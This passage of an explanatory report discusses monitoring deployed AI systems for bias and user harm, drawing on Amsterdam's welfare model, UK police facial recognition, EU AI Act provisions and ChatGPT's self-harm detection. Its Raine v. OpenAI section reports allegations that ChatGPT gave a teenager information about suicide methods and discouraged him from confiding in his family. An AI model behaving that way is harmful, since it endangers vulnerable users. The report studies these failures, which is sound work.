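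If a clinician needs 15 minutes to confirm a case and establish whether the software caught it in time, reviewing the 68 cases for the sepsis test would take roughly 17 hours. Reviewing all 336 monthly cases at Michigan would take 84 hours, about half of one clinician's working time. Reviewing a random fifth of them would take about 17 hours a month and still reach 68 cases in about that time. The small hospital would need little more than an hour a month, so its main difficulty is the shortage of cases. These estimates cover only diagnosed cases. Finding the patients whom everyone missed would take much longer, because a clinician would have to read the charts of many healthy people to find each one.

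## Detecting discrimination and other infringements of rights

A clinician who reviews charts for sepsis cases that everyone missed may notice that most of the patients are women. This could mean that the software works worse for women, or only that more women than men had sepsis that month. To find out, the hospital has to compare rates between the two groups. There are several rates it could compare, and they can support opposite conclusions.

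### Rates that contradict each other

Amsterdam's welfare department built a model called Smart Check to select benefit applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them and visit their homes, though a flag did not mean rejection. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology behind a journalistic investigation, breaks down the first version's results by citizenship. The false-negative rates below are calculated from its other figures.

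| Rate | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Whose true situation the city must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% | Nobody's |
| False-positive rate: flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% | Everybody's |
| False-negative rate: not flagged, out of those who did need investigating | 41% | 56% | Everybody's |
| False discovery rate: did not need investigating, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% | Flagged applicants' |
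| False-positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% | Flagged applicants' |

The model was much more likely to flag a foreign applicant with nothing to investigate than a Dutch applicant in the same position. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. A critic could cite the false-positive rates as proof of bias against foreigners, the city could cite the false discovery rates as proof of the opposite, and both sets of rates would be correct.

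The rates disagree because the two groups started from different places. According to the city's data, about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigating, against 47 per cent of the Dutch. If *p* is that share, one equation ties the rates together:

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

Here FDR is the false discovery rate and FNR is the false-negative rate. For the non-Dutch applicants, the equation gives 1.48 × 0.5 × 0.59, or 44 per cent. If *p* differs between two groups, a model that makes errors cannot have the same FDR, the same FNR and the same false-positive rate for both. A more accurate model can still narrow several of these gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it concludes that reducing one gap always widens another.

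The figures of 60 and 47 per cent are open to doubt because they depend on caseworkers' judgements about which past applications had needed investigating, and the city admitted that these labels were partly subjective. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect foreigners, some of the flags counted as correct were wrong, and every rate in the table except the selection rate understates the bias.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false-positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical in live use because investigators check flagged applications anyway, whereas the false-positive rate requires checking people the model did not flag. But the false-positive share would be a poor choice for sepsis or recruitment software because it does not count patients the software misses or qualified applicants it rejects.

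### What a gap shows in law

EU equality law prohibits direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or sex. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A gap between groups is evidence of disadvantage, and if it is large enough, a court can require the deployer to justify the practice. The gap alone is not enough to establish that the practice is unlawful.

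EU law sets no percentage at which a gap between groups becomes unlawful. Some auditors use a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines, under which each group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. The rule can mislead when the system imposes a burden. If a fraud model flags 4 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another, 96 and 98 per cent are not flagged, so the model passes easily even though it flags the first group twice as often.

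Whether unequal treatment is unlawful discrimination also depends on the characteristic it is based on. The EU's directive on racial equality does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, so the figures from Amsterdam do not by themselves prove racial discrimination. Being a parent is not a protected characteristic under the main equality directives either, but a system that wrongly flags parents may discriminate indirectly against women if most of those parents are mothers.

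A system can produce equal rates across groups and still be unlawful. For example, an employer that rejects one woman because she is pregnant breaks the law even if its software shortlists men and women equally often. Whether the provider must report a single case like hers depends on the disputed threshold for serious incidents. A gap in rates also doesn't prove that the system harmed any particular member of the group. Proving that takes a separate investigation.

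### How many people a comparison takes

Suppose a provider wants to find out whether its system's false-positive rate is 5 per cent for one group and 10 per cent for another. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

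All 430 must be people who should not have been flagged, because the false-positive rate is calculated only from them. If the smaller group makes up 4 per cent of such people, the provider has to follow up about 10,800 of them to find 430 in that group. Including everyone from the larger group in the comparison reduces the number needed somewhat. If the smaller group has the higher rate, about 290 of its members are then enough, but finding them still means following up more than 7,000 people. Detecting a difference between 5 and 6 per cent would take about 8,100 people in each group, which few deployers will ever have.

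A provider that already knows which group each person belongs to can avoid most of this work. It can draw equal samples from both groups and follow up not many more than 860 people, provided that most of them should not have been flagged. This is a strong practical argument for holding data on ethnicity.

Testing many groups creates false alarms, just as weekly checks do. With eight independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 34 per cent, and a provider that repeats the comparisons every month also needs sequential tests. Testing only a few broad groups can miss discrimination, because an average for all women can hide worse results for migrant women.

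### Article 4a and data that providers do not hold

Many providers cannot make these comparisons because they don't know people's ethnicity, religion or disability. EU data protection law treats all three as special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only on narrow grounds. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, which is one reason audits often cover only these. Amsterdam compared applicants by citizenship, so a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Suriname would normally have counted as Dutch.

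The 2026 Omnibus addressed the problem with a new Article 4a of the AI Act. It replaces an earlier paragraph that covered only providers of high-risk systems. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, these providers may "exceptionally" process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, as far as this is strictly necessary, on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
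- The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound to confidentiality see the data.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
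- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

Data protection law still applies alongside these conditions. Deployers of high-risk systems, and anyone who provides or deploys other AI systems, may use a separate route under the same conditions if the bias they are looking for is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This route does not require anyone to look for bias, so a bank may choose not to check whether its credit scores disadvantage a religious minority.

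It is doubtful whether providers may use Article 4a for continuous monitoring. The permission for providers refers to the bias checks in Article 10, which concern training, validation and testing data, and the Act defines testing data as data for evaluating a system before it goes on the market. On that reading, the permission does not cover monitoring a system in use. But Article 72 requires providers to evaluate throughout a system's lifetime whether it still meets requirements that include Article 10, and they can hardly do this for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity. The permission for deployers also makes little sense unless it covers systems in use, since deployers seldom have any others, and it would be odd if a hospital could check a live system for bias but the company responsible for the system could not.

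Article 4a is better read as allowing checks on live systems but not a permanent record of everyone's ethnicity. The terms "exceptionally" and "strictly necessary" fit an annual audit of a sample much better than a dashboard. The duty to delete is awkward even for an audit, because a provider that deletes the data as soon as it has corrected a bias would have to collect new data to see whether the correction lasts.

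The ban on sharing causes more trouble. If twelve hospitals each hold data on their patients' ethnicity, they cannot use Article 4a to send the individual records to the provider. Each hospital could instead count the system's errors among its own patients by ethnic group and send only the totals for the provider to add up, as long as the numbers are large enough not to identify anyone.

### Proxies, surveys and third parties

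A provider without data on ethnicity can guess it from names or postcodes. This is inexpensive and covers everyone, but wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. For example, a minority might make up 10 per cent of the people who should not have been flagged, and have a true false-positive rate of 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for everyone else. If guessing identifies 70 per cent of the minority and mislabels 5 per cent of the majority, the measured rates are about 8.0 and 5.2 per cent. The measured gap is then less than three points instead of five, and detecting it takes about three times as many people. Guessing can also exaggerate the gap, if the system treats the people with the most recognisable names worst. The legal restrictions on special-category data probably apply to inferred ethnicity too.

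Surveys let people describe themselves and are often the only source of data on religion or disability. But many people will not answer a question about religion from an office that has just investigated them. If three in ten respond, reaching the 10,800 people in the earlier calculation means contacting 36,000. Those who answer may also have had different experiences from those who don't.

A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, may already hold data on origin. The deployer sends it a list of people and the system's decisions, and gets back a table of error rates by group. Because the sensitive data stay with the third party, this fits the ban on sharing better than the alternatives, though both sides still need a lawful basis for linking the records. The exchange is too slow to give early warning, so the deployer could sensibly monitor a proxy for origin every month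 and have the statistics office check the result once a year.

Amsterdam kept the applicants' data, ran tests that Lighthouse Reports had designed, and gave the journalists totals for eight demographic characteristics. The journalists had to trust that the totals were genuine. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and an outside auditor who has only totals cannot find out why.

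Testing a system with made-up cases requires no sensitive data. For example, an employer can submit the same CV under two names and compare the scores. This shows whether the name affects the score, but not whether real applicants from a minority lose points for something else, such as a foreign degree.

### Amsterdam: a bias that changed direction

Amsterdam left gender, nationality and age out of Smart Check's 15 inputs. Before the model could affect anyone, the city ran it on welfare applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The team also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment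 To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that these errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases of people with non-Western nationalities counted for less if they had needed investigating and for more if they had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared in testing. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms, reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

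In 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreigners. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, although the city had built it to send fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

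How far the reversal can be trusted depends on the error rates behind the 22 per cent figure. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in six. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 per cent, it would do so in about one in thirty. The pilot was big enough to show that the correction could not be relied on. It was too small to establish much about smaller groups, because a group would have had to make up more than a quarter of all applicants to supply the 430 people in the earlier calculation.

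Nobody has fully explained what happened. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flag only about 7 per cent of people. But a low threshold does not explain why the errors shifted from foreigners to Dutch applicants. The city also could no longer compare the model with caseworkers, because the model replaced their first screening during the pilot.

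The city's own monitoring revealed the problem to the people running the pilot within months. They wanted another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs stopped the project. He later explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify such a biased pilot. The journalists then found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that the correction for nationality had made this worse. The city confirmed that it had never checked whether applicants had children.

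Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers whose bias it had measured, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The city's register entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the claim, made before the pilot, of more equal treatment.

Even so, this was better monitoring than most welfare applicants get. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. It dropped the model in 2023, after the journalists exposed its racial and gender biases. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have recognised the biases before using the model by examining the categories built into it. This takes little work and needs no data on ethnicity, but it would not have predicted the reversal in Amsterdam,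 where the inputs looked harmless.

### British police: a known bias and a reversed correction

Police in the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not apply, use facial recognition to compare photos of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photos. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. A wrong match harms a person in the database, who may become a suspect in someone else's crime.

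The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which avoided the problem of missing data by using photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, who had stated their own ethnicity and consented to the research. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's picture was in the database. In another 3,914 it was not, so any match above the threshold (the similarity score a picture needs to count as a possible match) was false.

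| Threshold | True match found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black people was almost 140 times the rate for white people. At 0.70, it was only about four times as high, but half of the searches for Black volunteers produced a false match. Comparing only the ratios would make the looser setting look fairer. The average for Black people also hides a large difference between women and men, whose rates at 0.80 were 9.9 per cent and 0.4 per cent respectively.

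These rates are less precise than one would expect from thousands of searches, because the volunteers included only 60 Black women, with about ten photos each. The laboratory's standard error for Black women is 2.6 percentage points, about twice what it would be if the searches were independent, presumably because photos of the same woman tend to fail together. Their true rate at 0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent, still far above the rate for white women.

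Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to internal documents reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Their national council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the next month after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, or from about 14,000 to 3,500 searches a month at the current volume.

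The forces had reason to worry about losing leads, since a system that misses a violent offender also leaves people in danger. But not every potential match is correct, and in the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 per cent of the true matches. Either most of the leads that the forces lost were false, or the stricter setting loses far more true matches on blurred CCTV images than on the volunteers' good photographs. Before the reversal, the police should have checked how many of the earlier matches investigators had confirmed for each ethnic group, which could have shown which explanation was right. A threshold of 0.85 was also worth trying, because in the test it removed more than nine in ten of the false matches at 0.80 and still found 97 per cent of the true ones.

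The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the Home Office states that the operational setting finds the true match in over 99 per cent of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold was about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are large. The Home Office said the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances".

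The data protection regulator, too, was unaware of the bias until late 2025. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said that her office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. This is weak evidence that the bias did no harm, because nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match, and people who were questioned and released may never learn that software had picked out their photo.

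The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation. That does not necessarily mean there is no gap. At the 0.85 setting, the old algorithm produced false matches in 1.2 per cent of searches for Black women and none for white women, but the laboratory found the variation at that setting too small to be statistically significant. A small test can miss a gap that would produce many false suspects over 25,000 searches a month. The police could also have updated the old algorithm sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that they were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and the vendor says that upgrades in between had greatly reduced the bias.

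In the meantime, the Home Office relied on trained officers, who must check every match and look for other evidence. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how this worked. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the inspectors found some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A week earlier, the government had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

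### Rights that no rate captures

A system can treat every group equally and still infringe everyone's rights. The Pulitzer Center's article mentions that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Those accusations would have been no more acceptable if they had affected all ethnic groups equally. Besides non-discrimination, Gasiola and colleagues list several rights in the EU's Charter that the AI Act protects, including human dignity, data protection, good administration and a fair trial. Error rates don't measure whether a system respects these rights.

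In 1984, Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three in the Netherlands, learned that a neighbour who worked for the social services had been secretly watching her home and noting a male friend's visits. The welfare office cut her benefits based on his notes, and she won in court. The notes may have been accurate, but the way the office obtained them infringed her rights. The infringement came to light because she knew what had happened and could challenge it.

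Software can make decisions harder to challenge. If a model flags an applicant, she may get a letter about "irregularities" that she cannot answer, because neither she nor the caseworker knows what raised her score. Punzi and colleagues explain that in recruitment, older programs that match weighted keywords are comparatively transparent, while newer ones convert the whole CV into numbers that are much harder to audit. A recruiter using a newer program may be unable to give a rejected applicant a real reason.

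Complaints are the best starting point for finding such cases, if somebody reads them to learn what happened instead of only counting them. A complaint that nobody would tell the person what they had done wrong points to a problem with the right to be heard. A complaint that an investigator went through a year of bank statements to check one address is about privacy. The provider also needs to see such complaints, at least in anonymised form, because what its software shows caseworkers may be the cause.

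Reviewing whole case files finds problems that nobody complained about. A lawyer or an experienced caseworker takes a random sample and asks the same things of each file:

- Did the person know that an AI system had played a part?
- Could she respond before the decision took effect?
- Did the official examine the evidence, or only the score?
- Did anyone collect more personal data than the case required?
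- If there was a mistake, how long did she wait for a correction?

This takes far fewer cases than comparing groups. If officials deny one person in twenty a proper chance to respond, a random sample of 59 files has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case. The British inspectors, who took this approach, found that officers had searched with blurred photos or photos of several people, and that the police had kept custody pictures they should have deleted. The laboratory's test could not have revealed either problem, because it used good photographs and did not check whether the pictures in the database should have been there.

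Reviewers can use impact assessments to decide what to look for. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a listed high-risk system, with an exception for critical infrastructure. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses recruitment software is exempt. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. The deployer must update the assessment when any of this changes and normally has to send the results to the market surveillance authority.

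The Omnibus lets deployers refer to their existing data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already meets one of these duties. It also calls for the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire, with an automated tool, so that deployers can comply "in a simplified manner". This saves duplicate work, but a deployer in a hurry could produce a document that covers data security thoroughly and hardly covers dignity or the right to be heard.

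Amsterdam's experience shows why a completed assessment should not be taken as proof that a system respects people's rights. The city completed a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, and its data protection officer and outside consultants approved the project. But a council representing benefit recipients opposed it, writing in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city had already dropped some inputs, including age, after earlier criticism from the council, but it went ahead with the pilot.

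An assessment is more useful for monitoring if the deployer turns each predicted risk into a check, with a date and a named person responsible. For Smart Check, the city could have responded to the council's objection by counting each month how many people were investigated without cause. If its list of affected groups had included parents, the city would have known to compare error rates for them too. An authority that receives such an assessment can ask a year later what the checks found.

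## Detecting harm to people in conversation with an AI system

The AI Act gives little protection to a person in crisis who confides in a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Such a chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, because ordinary conversation is not a listed use. The provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, and Article 55 adds duties for the most powerful underlying models. Neither rule sets out how to watch for signs that a user is becoming suicidal.

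Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on the purpose for which a company offers it, so a user who treats ChatGPT as a therapist does not change its classification. If a company markets a chatbot for diagnosing or treating depression, the chatbot is a medical device. It is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software of this kind. A chatbot offered for ranking job applicants is also high-risk, because the AI Act lists that use. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that turns another company's general chatbot into a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

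The largest body of experience in monitoring for harm to users still comes from chatbots. A chatbot's provider has both sides of the conversation on its own servers within seconds, so it does not have to wait for a deployer to share evidence. It also has a great many conversations; by late 2025, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. But the provider can't see what a user does after closing the app.

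### From a classifier to a person

Detection usually starts with a classifier, a model that scores each message or whole conversation for a danger such as self-harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also mentions reasoning models and blocklists. When the software flags a conversation, trained reviewers read it in context and consider any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer investigation or act on it. The chatbot can also change its reply without waiting for a reviewer.

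| Response | When OpenAI uses it | Who learns of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A more careful reply, with helpline numbers | The user shows signs of distress | Nobody else |
| Loss of the account | The user breaks the rules, for example by planning violence | Reviewers |
| Message to a parent | Software and reviewers detect possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to the parent's | Reviewers and the parent |
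| Message to a trusted contact | Reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm in an adult who has named a contact | Reviewers and the contact |
| Report to the police | Conversations show an imminent and credible risk to other people | Reviewers and the police |

OpenAI seems to have started using human reviewers for self-harm fairly recently. In September 2025, THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) listed human review among ChatGPT's existing safeguards only for potential harm to others. Families of people killed in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada also allege that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's flagged account to the police (Michigan Public, 2026).

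OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adult users to name another adult as their contact, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case, if possible within an hour. A notified contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but does not get a transcript. Because users agree in advance, this is easier to justify than an unexpected message to a relative. It doesn't help people who have nobody to name or who never expected a crisis, and an hour may be too long for someone in immediate danger.

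### Danger that no single message shows

Suppose a man tells a chatbot in March that he has lost his job, in April that he no longer sees his friends, and in May that he is looking for a new home for his dog. Each message could come from thousands of people who are in no danger, so a classifier that scores each message separately would miss the worrying pattern they form together.

A monitor that judges each message separately loses the evidence that builds up across messages. Suppose that 1,500 in a million users are at risk, and that a user at risk is 1.5 times as likely as any other user to make a hopeless remark. One such remark raises the probability that its writer is at risk from 0.15 per cent to about 0.22 per cent, too little to justify a response. Twenty independent remarks multiply the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and raise the probability to 83 per cent. Real remarks are not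 independent, and twenty on one bad evening are weaker evidence than twenty over two months, but most of the evidence still comes from adding remarks up, as it did with the running total for missed sepsis cases.

Flagging milder messages is a poor substitute. Even if a classifier wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless messages, someone who sends 300 harmless messages a day has a 59 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a month.

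The words in a harmful conversation may look harmless. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports Charbel Habib's description of the conversations that his son Mathias, who died at 15, had with ChatGPT. Habib said that "eudaimonia", the Greek philosophers' term for a flourishing life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He believes that ChatGPT convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. This is a father's account in a pending lawsuit, but it shows how a search for alarming words could miss harm, since no list of such words would include either term.

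OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to deal with risk that builds up slowly. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the company's tests of risk spread over several conversations, safe replies improved by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A rise from 40 to 56 per cent and a rise from 70 to 97 per cent are both improvements of about 39 per cent, but the first would leave 44 per cent of replies unsafe.

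The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more because a note that wrongly records a suicide plan could affect how ChatGPT responds to that user for as long as OpenAI keeps the note.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often users show three kinds of warning sign. The last column applies these estimates to Platformer's figure of 800 million weekly users.

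| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

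To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asked outside clinicians to check its definitions, and looked for matching conversations in real use. It acknowledges that its detection system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. With signs this rare, even a small error rate can change the result greatly. If *f* is the share of users the system flags, *s* the share of real cases it catches and *e* the share of other users it wrongly flags, the true share is

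(*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

Suppose the system flagged 0.15 per cent of users. If it caught 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else, the true share would be 0.06 per cent. If it caught half of the real cases and never flagged anyone wrongly, the true share would be 0.30 per cent, five times as high. OpenAI gave neither error rate in its post and did not say whether it had corrected for them, so 1.2 million is a rough order of magnitude at best.

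A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are involved over a year. If the same users show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share is also 0.15 per cent, but if they are different people each week, it is 52 times as high, or 7.8 per cent. In the first case a small group would need lasting help, and in the second a very large group would need brief help.

In its April and May 2026 posts on the subject, OpenAI describes such cases as rare but gives no new rates. It had already warned that later measurements might not be comparable with its first ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell from its posts whether the problem is growing.

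OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5, its main model at the time, reduced the share of ChatGPT replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 per cent in real use. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91 per cent of the updated model's replies passed OpenAI's automated grading, up from 77 per cent. Clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies on this subject from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing between two ratings at random. These figures measure replies against standards that OpenAI set, so a reply can score well even if the user ignores it and comes to harm.

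### Why most flags can be false

Because so few users are at risk, even a good classifier can produce mostly false flags. Take one million weekly users, of whom 1,500 are at risk, which matches OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest produces

0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350 true flags

0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985 false flags

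Only about 12 per cent of the flags are right, although the classifier is right about 99 per cent of the users. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, a service with 800 million users would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. A provider can reduce the number of flags by setting a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more people. The error rates in this table are invented:

| Per million weekly users | Loose threshold | Medium | Strict |
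|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people at risk caught | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Share of other users wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| True flags | 1,350 | 1,050 | 750 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 999 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 51% | 88% |
| People at risk missed | 150 | 450 | 750 |
| Hours of review a week | 945 | 171 | 71 |

A second, slower model can do better than a stricter threshold alone. Suppose it rechecks the 11,335 conversations flagged at the loose setting, keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and wrongly keeps 5 per cent of the false ones. Reviewers then receive 1,215 true flags and about 500 false ones, so 71 per cent are correct. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first, because reviewers still have to read any conversation that both models wrongly flag, such as one containing a dark short story.

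The provider can also set a different threshold for each response to a flag. Showing a helpline number to 9,985 people who do not need it does little damage, though some may find it irritating and stop confiding. If the provider wrote to a relative after every flag at the loose setting, it would needlessly alarm about seven families for each one it rightly warned. Reviewers who see seven false flags for every true one may start dismissing flags too quickly, like nurses who get too many sepsis alerts. The provider could test for this by mixing confirmed cases into the flags they review.

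False flags also intrude on users' privacy. If the errors in the loose setting fell at random, about 41 per cent of the users who were never at risk would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the errors probably fall mostly on particular groups, such as novelists, nurses, bereaved people and those who talk about a crisis they have survived. A stranger may then read some of the most private things these users have written. In eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, the suicide-prevention expert Shelby Rowe warns that human moderation would raise privacy concerns, but she also doubts that AI can understand distress well enough to respond properly.

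OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. In the EU, conversations about a user's mental health contain health data, a special category under the GDPR. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if that person is unable to consent, and most people using a chatbot can consent, so a provider will usually need the user's explicit consent or another legal ground.

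Measuring how many at-risk people the classifier misses intrudes on privacy even more, because reviewers have to read conversations it did not flag. At the strict setting, about one unflagged user in 1,300 is at risk, so reviewers would have to read roughly 1,300 people's conversations to find one missed case. Without this review, a provider cannot know what share of at-risk users the classifier catches. The provider could limit the intrusion by asking for volunteers, but they, like people who answer surveys, may not be typical users.

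### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, and their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that its systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. According to figures from the suit in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen’s Suicide*, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent.

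The parents also allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. They accuse OpenAI of weakening its safeguards beforehand. They say the company replaced a flat refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation in May 2024, and removed the subject from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. By their account, his chats rose from a few dozen a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April.

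OpenAI denies responsibility for a teenager's death by suicide. In its court filing, it calls the death a tragedy but argues that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. OpenAI also blames misuse, because its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT’s responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide*).

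The court has not decided which account is right. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers the Raine case. On 1 December 2026, KQED reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

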